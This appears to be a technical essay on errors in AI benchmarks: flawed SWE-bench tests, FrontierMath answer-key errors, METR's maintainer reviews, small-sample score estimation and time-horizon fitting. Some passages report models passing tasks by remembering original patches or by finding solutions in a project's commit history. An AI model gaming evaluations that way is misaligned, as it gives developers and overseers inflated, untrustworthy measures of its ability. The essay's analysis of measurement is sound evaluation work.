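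The test result is the proxy measurement. The reference would be an expert's review of the patch, ideally by one of the project's maintainers, who decide which changes go into its code. An expert can recognize a correct patch that works differently from the original and notice faults that no test covers. Rejecting correct patches lowers the tests' sensitivity, and accepting inadequate ones lowers their specificity.

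### Tests that reject correct patches

In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove unfair problems from SWE-bench. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Progress on this set later slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark.

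The auditors examined 138 problems, 27.6 percent of the set, that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked the faults they reported. They found serious flaws in at least 59.4 percent of the problems, or 82:

- In 49 problems, the tests were too narrow, because they required details that a correct patch doesn't need.
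- In 26, the tests were too wide, because they checked for functions that the issue did not mention.
- The other 7 had miscellaneous flaws.

For example, one issue is a request for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the issue, so a working patch that uses a different name fails. Another issue describes one fault in a mathematical function, but the original patch fixed three, and the tests check for all three.

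The 82 flawed problems are 16.4 percent of the benchmark. Their effect on a model's score depends on how good the model is, because a weak model would have failed most of them anyway. The table assumes that the flawed tests reject every correct patch, and that with fair tests a model would solve the same share of these problems as of the other 418.

| Score | Problems failed | Correct patches rejected | Share of failures due to the tests |
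|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 490 | 2 | 0.4% |
| 20% | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| 50% | 250 | 49 | 20% |
| 80% | 100 | 78 | 78% |

A model that scores 80 percent has solved 400 of the 418 sound problems, so its true success rate would be about 96 percent. On these assumptions, no model could score above 83.6 percent. A developer who saw scores level off near that point might wrongly conclude that the models had stopped improving.

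The 59.4 percent rate of flawed problems applies only to the 138 problems in the audit, which OpenAI chose because a model had trouble with them. Unfair tests are one cause of such trouble, so the other 362 problems probably have a lower rate of tests that reject correct work. They may still include tests that are too lenient, which an audit of failures is unlikely to find. The engineers judged problems rather than individual patches, so the audit does not measure the tests' sensitivity.

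Models can also pass flawed tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. If all 31 are among the 82, the other 51 would account for at most about half the failures of a model that scores 80 percent.

Some of these successes probably come from memorization. One problem requires a parameter called "edit_only", which the issue does not specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had introduced a parameter with this name. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some problems, which suggests that their training data included those problems. Two models that program equally well can therefore get different scores because one has memorized the name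 that a narrow test requires.

### High scores on broken tasks

In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Its tasks also come from the histories of software projects, but they are longer and more realistic. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 percent of those tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation.

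An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher used their reports to judge 200 tasks broken (27.4 percent). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and 249 were judged broken in this review (34.1 percent).

A score of 80.3 percent means the model passed 587 tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. With the lower count of 200 broken tasks, it must have passed at least 56 of them.

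This is possible because a model can still pass some broken tasks. Some tests barely check the requested feature, so an incomplete patch can pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4 percent of all tasks (about 69), while the agents' review gave 4.1 percent (about 30). Even if the model passed all of these, it also passed tasks with other faults, such as strict tests or misleading instructions. There were at least 36 such passes by the engineers' count, or at least 26 by the agents'.

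A model can pass a strict test by guessing the expected detail from nearby code or by remembering the original patch. It may also find the solution in the project's commit history, the record of past changes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models found solutions this way. The 80.3 percent score may therefore reflect undeserved passes as well as undeserved failures, and OpenAI's audit does not show which are more common.

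*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the whole benchmark, which found that 15 to 24 percent of tasks were unsolvable because of ambiguities or narrow tests. This is one person's estimate, but it is close to OpenAI's two counts, which come to 23 and 25 percent without the tasks whose main fault was lenient tests.

The share of lenient tests is less certain, because OpenAI did not give the other 445 tasks the deeper review. Its filter relied partly on records of failed attempts. An incomplete patch that passes leaves no such record, so the filter may have missed many lenient tests.

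### Errors in an answer key

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research institute. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research level. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number. Even if the grader compares this answer with the stored one correctly, the grade can be wrong because the stored answer is wrong or the problem's wording doesn't match what its author meant.

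In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch released a new version in June that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), Epoch corrected 123 and removed 5 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 of the 50 in Tier 4.

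According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), all scores are higher on the new version and model rankings are similar. The table shows three scores before and after the correction. The earlier scores come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. The later ones come from *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consultancy Digital Applied, which took them from another site's leaderboard.

| | Before | After |
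|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52.4% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, Tier 4 | 39.6% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.5, Tier 4 | 35.4% | 72.5% |

The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives a similar figure of about 75 percent for GPT-5.5 on Tier 4.

Before the correction, 128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 had errors. If the grader rejected the right answer on all of them, a mathematician who solved every problem would have scored 57 percent. GPT-5.5 Pro's score of 52.4 percent may therefore have been close to the highest the answer key allowed, although it suggested that the model could solve about half the problems.

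The correction cannot explain all of the rise on Tier 4. Epoch scores models on the problems it keeps private, which numbered 48 in the old version of that tier and 41 in the new one. The percentages for GPT-5.5 Pro correspond to 19 and 32 right answers, an increase of 13. Epoch corrected only 12 problems in Tier 4, so something else must have contributed even if the model gained a point on every one. The two runs may have used different settings, and a model's results vary by chance. The increase on Tiers 1 to 3 was about 98 answers and Epoch corrected 123 problems, so the correction could account for the whole rise on those tiers.

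A smaller repair shows more directly that benchmark errors lower the scores of strong models more than those of weak ones. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes two faulty problems that Epoch fixed in January 2026. The grader had been marking correct answers to one problem as wrong. When Epoch re-graded the old answers, only GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 gained a point. The other problem was misstated, so Epoch gave a corrected version to every model that had scored above 10 percent on the tier, and only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it. Weaker models gained nothing because they could not solve the problems in either form.

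Answer keys outside mathematics can be faulty too. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* discusses an analysis by FutureHouse, which builds AI research tools. FutureHouse found that published research directly contradicted the answers to 29 percent (±3.7 points) of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, another difficult benchmark. Some of those answers may still be right, because published research can also be wrong.

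### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

Lenient tests raise scores, and finding them requires experts to review patches that passed. METR, a nonprofit organization that evaluates AI systems, has done this twice. In 2025, its own staff reviewed patches from one model on 18 tasks. The human solutions to these tasks changed more than 500 lines of code on average. The study had no human baseline, so METR could not separate faults in the patches from strictness in the reviewers.

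For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI patches, most of which had passed the tests. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed patch to a project, and merging means accepting it.) The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 and covered 95 issues. The human solutions changed only about 17 lines on average. METR did not tell the maintainers who or what wrote each patch, but they may sometimes have guessed.

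The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 percent of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. For example, a model with 34 percent of its patches accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50 percent.

The average test score was 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rate after adjusting for their strictness. The published counts imply that about 56 percent of the models' patches passed the tests, while maintainers would have accepted about 21 percent, or 31 percent after the adjustment. So even with the adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed would be unacceptable.

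The adjustment is uncertain. With only 47 human patches, the 68 percent baseline has a 95 percent margin of error of about 13 points either way, which METR's intervals do not include. A baseline of 55 percent would reduce the gap to about 18 points, and one of 81 percent would widen it to about 30, so the gap would remain at any plausible baseline. Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones and never accept a bad patch.

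Whether these rejections count as test errors depends on the reference. Some patches did not fix the issue or broke other code, which a test suite should have caught. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests were never meant to check. These working patches should count as successes if the goal is to learn whether a model can fix a bug, but not if the goal is to learn how much work is left for the maintainers.

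The review differed from ordinary practice. Maintainers could not run their usual automatic checks and ignored missing tests, which could have helped the models. But each model had only one attempt, while a human programmer normally revises a patch after comments. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work, and thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems.

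METR also had maintainers review 31 patches that failed the tests, covering 27 issues, to look for correct patches that had been wrongly rejected. They found a valid patch for only one issue. This could still be consistent with OpenAI's audit, because a test that rejects some correct patches also rejects incorrect ones, and most failing patches from weaker models are probably incorrect. OpenAI also picked problems that a strong model had failed repeatedly, while METR's came from only three projects. With a sample of only 27 issues, the true share with a wrongly rejected patch could be as high as 19 percent.

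### Whether one correction factor could work

METR's averages suggest multiplying a SWE-bench Verified score by about 0.55 to estimate the share of patches maintainers would accept, so a score of 80 percent would become 44 percent. Correcting only for the flawed tests that OpenAI found would mean dividing by 0.836 instead, which would raise the same score to 96 percent. Because tests can both pass bad patches and reject good ones, a developer estimating the true figure would need to know the tests' sensitivity and specificity, as with an LLM judge, and both would have to hold for the model being scored.

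The evidence suggests that they vary. METR's adjusted gap was 18 points for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, 23 for the documentation tool Sphinx and 43 for the testing tool pytest. Maintainers also rejected GPT-5's patches for poor code quality substantially more often than those of Anthropic's models, so a single factor would overrate GPT-5. The models also differ in how much of the benchmark they have memorized.

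It is less clear whether the gap widens as models improve. Acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that had been the best at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The size of the correction depends on the unit. METR converted the results into the length of task that a model completes half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes by the tests and about 8 minutes by the maintainers' decisions.

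FrontierMath has scores for both its original and corrected versions, which allows a rough test of adjusting old scores by a single factor. The adjustment divides an old score by the share of problems without errors, which was 57 percent in Tiers 1 to 3 and 62 percent in Tier 4. For GPT-5.5 Pro, this gives 91 percent on Tiers 1 to 3, close to the 87.7 percent it later scored, but only 64 percent on Tier 4, well below the later 78.0 percent. The comparison is imprecise because Tier 4 has so few problems, but it gives no reason to trust a factor over repaired problems. Repairing a problem also shows which models can solve it, while a factor only adjusts the total score.

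### The cost of auditing passes and failures

Auditing the problems takes a lot of work, but the results can be reused for every model later tested on the benchmark. OpenAI's audit of 138 problems required at least 828 reviews, and auditing all 500 the same way would take 3,000. Gabor notes in *Every Benchmark is Broken* that the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2, another benchmark for AI agents, received an average of three hours of human review each. At that rate, 500 problems would take 1,500 hours, or nearly nine months of full-time work for one person.

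Auditing the patches has to start again with each new model, but a random sample is enough to estimate the score. Suppose a model passes 400 problems and fails 100. Experts review 160 random passes and reject 30 percent of them, then review 40 random failures and find that half are correct. The corrected score is:

0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66%

The 95 percent margin of error for these 500 problems is about 5 points either way. The experts would have raised the score to 90 percent if they had reviewed only failures, and lowered it to 56 percent if they had reviewed only passes.

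The audit takes 200 reviews per model if one expert's decision is enough for each patch. But METR's maintainers rejected 15 of the 47 human patches that their own projects had accepted, so a more reliable reference would need several reviewers per patch. With three, the audit would take 600 reviews per model.

AI agents can reduce the cost of checking the problems. Digital Applied reports that early human reviews of FrontierMath suggested errors in about 5 percent of problems, far fewer than the AI-assisted review found. But on SWE-bench Pro, the agents identified lenient tests as the main fault in fewer than half as many tasks as the engineers did. Lenient tests raise scores, so a developer who relied on such agents alone would miss more of the errors that raise a score than of those that lower it.

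## Small benchmark samples used to predict full scores

Even a benchmark with perfect tests and answer keys can be too expensive to run often. In *tinyBenchmarks* (2024), Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues write that testing one model on HELM, a large suite of benchmarks, takes more than 4,000 hours of processor time or costs over $10,000 in fees. Developers may also want to test dozens of saved versions of a model during training, or the same model with different prompts. Many therefore run only a small part of a benchmark and estimate the full score from it.

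The score on a small part of the benchmark is the proxy measurement, and the full score is the reference. Any errors in the items (individual questions or tasks) affect the reference too. The paired sample consists of earlier models already run on every item. Public leaderboards supply such results for hundreds of models, so building the paired sample often requires no new runs.

### Three ways to estimate the full score

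The simplest method is to draw items at random and report the share that the model gets right. It needs no earlier models. If the true score is p and the sample has n items, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a model that scores 70 percent on the full benchmark, an estimate from 100 random items has a standard error of 4.6 points and an average absolute error of about 3.7 points.

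A second method fits a regression to earlier models' results to predict a model's full score from its results on the chosen items. This is a reference-on-proxy fit in which each item is a proxy with its own weight. An item that only the better models solve gets a large weight. With 50 items and perhaps 60 earlier models, ordinary least squares would fit chance patterns, so researchers often use ridge regression, which penalizes large weights.

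The third method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. It assigns each model an ability and each item a difficulty. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) gives the simplest version:

probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

A model has a 50 percent probability of answering an item correctly when its ability equals the item's difficulty, and a sets how steeply that probability rises with ability. Earlier models' results provide estimates of the item difficulties. A new model's results on a few items then provide an estimate of its ability, which the formula uses to predict its results on the remaining items.

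Suppose a is 1 and a benchmark has 500 easy items (difficulty −1), 300 medium ones (1) and 200 hard ones (3). A developer tests a new model on 20 of the medium items.

| Medium items right | Estimated ability | Easy items | Medium items | Hard items | Estimated full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 1.0 | 88% | 50% | 12% | 61% |
| 15 of 20 | 2.1 | 96% | 75% | 29% | 76% |
| 19 of 20 | 3.9 | 99% | 95% | 72% | 93% |

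The estimate becomes less stable near a perfect score. An eleventh right answer raises it by 3 points, but a twentieth raises it by 7, to 100 percent, because a higher ability always fits a perfect result better. This is a form of saturation, since the medium items cannot distinguish between very strong models. If every earlier model failed the hard items, the data do not show how hard those items are, so the prediction for a stronger model depends on a guess about their difficulty.

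### An error of two points from 100 items

Maia Polo and colleagues showed that a small set of items can predict a full benchmark score well. They used a version of item response theory in which each model has several abilities. They grouped items with similar parameters into clusters, chose one item from each, and weighted it by the size of its cluster. Their final estimate combines the weighted average score on the chosen items with the item response formula's predictions for the untested items.

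On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with about 14,000 items in 57 subjects, 100 chosen items predicted the full score with an average error of about 2 points. A random sample would need about 330 items to do as well for a model that scores 70 percent. When the 395 models were split at random into fitting and test sets, the error stayed within 4 points for all but one very weak model.

The researchers also fitted the method on older models and tested it on the newest quarter, with similar results. This was only a partial test of extrapolation, because a newer model on a public leaderboard is not necessarily stronger than all the earlier ones. They warned that a rapid rise in capabilities could cause errors and recommended regularly updating the items and parameters with results from newer models.

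### Models stronger than all the earlier ones

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested extrapolation directly in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, 18 for language and one for image recognition, with results from 83 to 448 models on each. Every method could use only 50 items per new model. In the first test, a random three quarters of the models served as the earlier models and the rest as the new ones. In the second, the weakest half served as the earlier models and the strongest 30 percent as the new ones. The researchers repeated each test 100 times.

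The table shows the average absolute error in percentage points.

| Method | New models similar to earlier ones | New models stronger than earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random sample with ridge regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Best of 10,000 random samples, with ridge regression | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Lasso, a regression that also selects the items | 3.6 | 16.6 |
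| Joint optimization of items and weights | 3.0 | 8.2 |
| Principal component analysis, which fills in missing results | 3.7 | 14.9 |
| Item clusters, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Item clusters with regression | 3.6 | 13.4 |
| Item response theory | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Item response theory combined with clusters (from *tinyBenchmarks*) | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

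For similar models, ridge regression on a random sample beat nearly all of the more elaborate methods. Searching through 10,000 samples for the best one reduced the error by only another 0.2 points. Learning how item results relate to the full score therefore matters much more than choosing the items.

Zhang and colleagues' averages don't support their further claim that a plain random sample of twice the size beats every method even for similar models. A plain sample of 100 items had an average error of 3.3 points, while ridge regression had an average error of 2.9 with only 50. Regression therefore reduces the number of items needed, as long as the new model resembles the earlier ones.

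For stronger models, the same regression had almost three times the error of the plain average. With 200 items, the plain average's error fell to 2.0 points, but the regression's was still 11.1. The *tinyBenchmarks* method had a much smaller error than the regression, but at 4.7 points it was no better than the plain average. With 200 items it was slightly worse than the plain average (2.5 points against 2.0).

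The second test is harder than many real cases, because a developer would normally have results for the best earlier models as well as the weaker half, and a new model may be only slightly better than the best earlier ones. On the image benchmark ImageNet, the researchers used only earlier models below 80 percent accuracy. Regression still worked for new models similar to these but became much less accurate for better ones.

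The researchers also measured how often a new model and the earlier ones succeeded and failed on the same items, beyond what their scores alone would predict. Prediction errors tended to be larger when this similarity was lower, under every method except the plain average.

### A curve fitted from 40 to 70 percent

A simple example shows why regression can fail at high scores. Suppose the earlier models' full scores are spread evenly from 40 to 70 percent, and each model has answered its own random 50 items. The variance of the full scores is 75 squared points, and sampling noise adds about 48 to the variance of the sample scores. The slope of the reference-on-proxy fit is therefore 75/123, or 0.61, and the line is:

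estimate = 21.5 + 0.61 × sample score

For models like the earlier ones, this line reduces the root mean square error from 6.9 to 5.4 points. A new model with a true score of 90 percent will get about 90 percent of a random sample right, but the line converts this to an estimate of 76 percent. Even if the model answers all 50 items correctly, the estimate is only 82 percent. Fitting the line to more models from the same range would not help, because the slope would stay the same.

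Regressing sample score on full score and then inverting the fit avoids this error. Randomly chosen items give the right score on average at every level, so the regression has a slope of 1, and inverting it returns the plain average of the sampled items.

Testing each model on 500 items would raise the slope to 0.94 and reduce the shortfall to about 2 points. The regressions in the 2025 study improved much less with more items, probably because each extra item added another weight to estimate from the same limited set of models.

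Choosing the sample's items carefully can make its predictions worse for strong models. The items that best separate models scoring between 40 and 70 percent on the full benchmark may all be easy for a model that scores 90 percent. That model would then get the same perfect score on the sample as one that scores 97 percent on the full benchmark.

### A correction that keeps the random sample

AIPW, the one method that beat the plain average in both tests, starts from a random sample and adjusts it. For each new model, the developer fits a regression on the tested items that predicts whether the model will solve an item from how earlier models did on it. The developer then applies this regression to every item in the benchmark. With n tested items out of N, the estimate is:

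sample score + (1 − n/N) × (average prediction for untested items − average prediction for tested items)

Suppose a model gets 84 percent of 50 random items right, from a benchmark of 1,000. The regression predicts 80 percent for the tested items and 83 percent for the others, which suggests that the sample is harder than the rest. The correction adds 0.95 × 3 points, for an estimate of about 87 percent. If the regression were 10 points too low on both groups, the 3-point difference would be the same, and so would the estimate. The method uses the same idea as prediction-powered inference, with earlier models in place of a judge.

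For stronger models, AIPW had a lower error than the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but the average reduction was only 12.6 percent, compared with 30.4 percent for similar models. A developer could get the same reduction by testing about 65 random items instead of 50. With 200 items, the gain for stronger models fell to 2.3 percent. Zhang and colleagues recommend AIPW, but add that testing more random items can be competitive where earlier models' results are expensive to obtain.

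### The plain random sample as a fallback

A plain random sample has no curve to extrapolate, and its standard error is smaller for a very strong model than for an average one:

| Random items | True score 50% | True score 70% | True score 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 points | 6.5 points | 4.2 points |
| 100 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| 400 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

A developer needs about 860 items to estimate a score of around 90 percent to within 2 points at 95 percent confidence. That is 6 percent of MMLU, but more items than many smaller benchmarks contain. When the sample (n items) is a large part of the benchmark (N items), the standard error shrinks to √(1 − n/N) times the value in the table.

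In practice the developer has to use the sample score in place of the true score p. This fails if the model answers every sampled item correctly, because the formula then gives a standard error of zero, even though a model with a true score of 94 percent has about a 5 percent chance of answering all 50 random items correctly.

Drawing items at random also makes it possible to check a regression's estimate against the plain average. In the example above, the plain average would be about 90 and the regression estimate 76. This 14-point gap is more than three times the standard error, which strongly suggests that the regression does not fit the new model. The check does not work with specially chosen items, because their plain average is not a valid estimate of the full score.

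### Research from 2026

Later work has improved predictions for similar models but has not overturned the finding about stronger ones. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, choose items that are informative about the full score but do not duplicate each other, then predict that score using a form of ridge regression that also accounts for pairs of items. When results from at least 30 earlier models were available, this method had the smallest errors on benchmarks with right-or-wrong answers.

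However, its estimates were too high for the weakest models and too low for the strongest. Bowyer and colleagues advise against using it for models much better or worse than the earlier ones. When they predicted stronger models' scores from weaker models' scores, AIPW was the best method. Their own method generally remained the best for model families missing from the paired sample, so predicting scores for an unfamiliar family seems to be less of a problem than predicting much higher scores.

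*ZipBench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) needs full results from only six models to build a small benchmark. It combines these results by majority vote to imitate additional models. When tested on models not used to build them, its small versions of more than 100 benchmarks had average errors between 0.2 and 2 points. These figures do not overturn the 2025 finding, because an average over all the test models does not show how large the error is for the strongest ones.

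The advantage over a random sample of the same size also varies between benchmarks. The smallest version of MMLU, with 446 items, had an average error of 1.7 points, about what a random sample of that size would give for a model scoring 70 percent. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation of a text, 147 items gave an error of 1.2 points, compared with about 2.6 points for a random sample of that size and a model scoring 80 percent.

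Adaptive testing chooses each item based on the model's earlier answers. An item is most informative when the model has an even chance of solving it. In the simple version of item response theory, an item that the model has a 95 percent chance of solving provides about a fifth as much information. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) cites reductions of up to 90 percent in the number of items, but notes that these methods usually need a bank of items whose difficulties have already been estimated. For a record-setting model, the most useful items are those that earlier models mostly failed, and the difficulty estimates for these items are the least certain.

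Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, reviewed 119 papers on shrinking benchmarks. They conclude that methods based on past results may lose their advantage when models improve a lot, and that random sampling can still be competitive. They cite the 2025 study for this, so their review is not independent confirmation.

### Estimating scores and ranking models

A method can estimate scores badly and still put models in the right order. In the example above, models with true scores of 80 and 90 percent would get average estimates of about 70 and 76, which are far too low but still in the right order. As with judges' scores, the right order is enough to choose between two models but not to decide whether one has passed a threshold, such as 85 percent.

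Researchers report rank correlation separately from score error. Huang and colleagues report an average rank correlation of about 0.98 between small and full benchmarks. Like any correlation, this figure depends on how widely the models' scores vary, and it would be lower for a group of models that all score near 90 percent.

Suppose two models have true scores of 90 and 88 percent, and each answers its own random 50 items. The standard error of the difference is 6.3 points, so the better model has only about a 63 percent chance of scoring higher, counting a tie as half a win. Giving both models the same items helps, because an item that both solve or both fail adds no noise to the difference. If the models get different results on 10 percent of items, the standard error falls to 4.5 points and the chance rises to about 67 percent. It would still take about 1,000 shared items to make the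 2-point gap twice its standard error.

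## Measuring how long a task an AI system can complete

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by researchers at METR, proposed measuring models by the length of the tasks they can complete. This is easier to interpret than a benchmark score of, say, 80 percent, which doesn't indicate how much of a person's work a model could do. The researchers arranged tasks by how long skilled people need to complete them and looked for the length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50 percent time horizon.

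The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. (The geometric mean of 1 hour and 4 hours is 2 hours.) If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates how long it would take a person. The estimate is a proxy for the measured human time, which is the reference.

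A time horizon measures task difficulty. METR (2026) pointed out in a January note that people often mistake it for the length of time an AI system can work alone. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

### Fitting the curve

METR runs a model several times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula:

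probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log h − log t)))

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the item response formula again, with log h as the model's ability and log t as the task's difficulty. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed results most probable, after giving less weight to tasks that belong to a family of similar ones.

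Suppose a model attempts 18 tasks at each of four lengths:

| Task length | Tasks solved | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 of 18 | 8 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 12 of 18 | 2 to 1 |
| 4 hours | 6 of 18 | 1 to 2 |
| 16 hours | 2 of 18 | 1 to 8 |

The odds of success fall by a factor of four each time the task length quadruples, so β is 1. The odds are 1 to 1 at 2 hours, the midpoint between 1 and 4 hours on a logarithmic scale, so the horizon h is 2 hours. The 80 percent horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), or 30 minutes.

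Real results are less regular. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks, failed every attempt at about another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running a model more times on the same tasks therefore adds little information about how well it does at a given length, and a better estimate requires more tasks.

### Where the tasks run out

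In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, a new version of its suite that has 228 tasks, up from 170. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but only 5 of those had measured human times. Five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, and none was over 30 hours.

With five tasks, one more success raises the observed rate by 20 points. A model scores 40 percent if it solves two tasks and 60 percent if it solves three, so a single task can determine whether it lands above or below 50 percent. If a model either always solves or always fails each task, the standard error of the rate is about 22 points.

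The logistic curve makes the estimate steadier by also using results on shorter tasks, but this assumes that the curve keeps its shape for the longest tasks. The curve also can't provide an upper limit if a model solves most of the longest tasks, as the journalist Timothy Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, the upper end of which is more than twice the length of the longest task.

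A few tasks can change a time-horizon estimate substantially. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's estimated horizon fell by 40 percent, to about 7 hours. Almost all of the drop came from removing RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks on which the model had done very well. METR found no sign that the model had memorized these tasks.

Even when the best models had shorter horizons, the suite had few tasks near those lengths. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that mattered for the best models in 2025. The January expansion lowered the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But the new tasks also changed the estimates themselves, raising GPT-5's horizon by 55 percent and lowering that of one early GPT-4 version by 57 percent. METR's *February 2026 progress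 report* (2026) described the expanded suite as already nearly saturated.

### Why a modelling fix moved the strongest models most

Until March 2026, METR's fitting method included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and had less effect on earlier models.

The table shows how the slope, β, affects three imaginary models. Each curve is fixed at the model's success rate on one-hour tasks, and only β changes.

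| Success on one-hour tasks | Horizon with β = 0.65 | Horizon with β = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.1 minutes | 8.3 minutes |
| 50% | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 80% | 8.4 hours | 7.2 hours |

A shallow curve falls from 80 to 50 percent success over a wider range of task lengths, so it overstates the strong model's horizon. It understates the weak model's horizon for the same reason, and the model in the middle is unaffected. Real curves are not fixed at any point, but the suite has few tasks beyond a strong model's horizon, so the model's results constrain its curve mainly at shorter task lengths. METR notes that the data constrained the fit less for Opus 4.6, then the top model, than for other models, so the modelling assumptions influenced its fit more.

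The same weakness means that failures on very easy tasks can raise a strong model's horizon. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on a task of a few minutes, so an occasional failure there makes the whole curve shallower. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved.

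METR also tried about a dozen other curves, including isotonic regression and versions that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks. For Opus 4.6, the highest 50 percent horizon across these curves was about 1.5 times the lowest. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all models best predicted results on task families left out of the fit. With a shared slope, easy tasks distort a single model's curve less, but the shared slope would be wrong if models differ in how quickly their success rate declines as tasks get longer.

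In all these curves, human time is the measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, instead used the results of 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty rises with human time. On a logarithmic time scale, difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rose in a nearly straight line elsewhere. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

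### Errors in the human times

Human times are uncertain even when METR measures them. According to METR's analysis, 80 percent of individual timings are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, defined as the average time many people would need. Averaging several people's times reduces this error. METR checked its estimated times on a paired sample of tasks, for which a researcher had made an estimate before anyone was timed. In this sample, 80 percent of the estimates were within a factor of four of the measured times.

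This noise flattens the success curve, as noise in a predictor flattens a fitted line, and so overstates the horizons of strong models. The tasks that appear longest are also likely to be ones whose lengths METR has overestimated. Suppose the true lengths are log-normally distributed with a median of one hour and a standard deviation of 1.5 in natural log units, and the estimates have the noise that METR found, a standard deviation of 1.05 in the same units. Tasks estimated at 16 hours would then have a typical true length of about 6.4 hours.

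METR tried two corrections. The first treated every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task, which lowered recent models' horizons by 10 to 15 percent. The second added more random noise to the human times, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated that trend backwards to estimate the horizon without noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36 percent, to 7 hours 38 minutes. However, METR had no data to check the extrapolation and could not rule out a true reduction anywhere from 0 to 60 percent.

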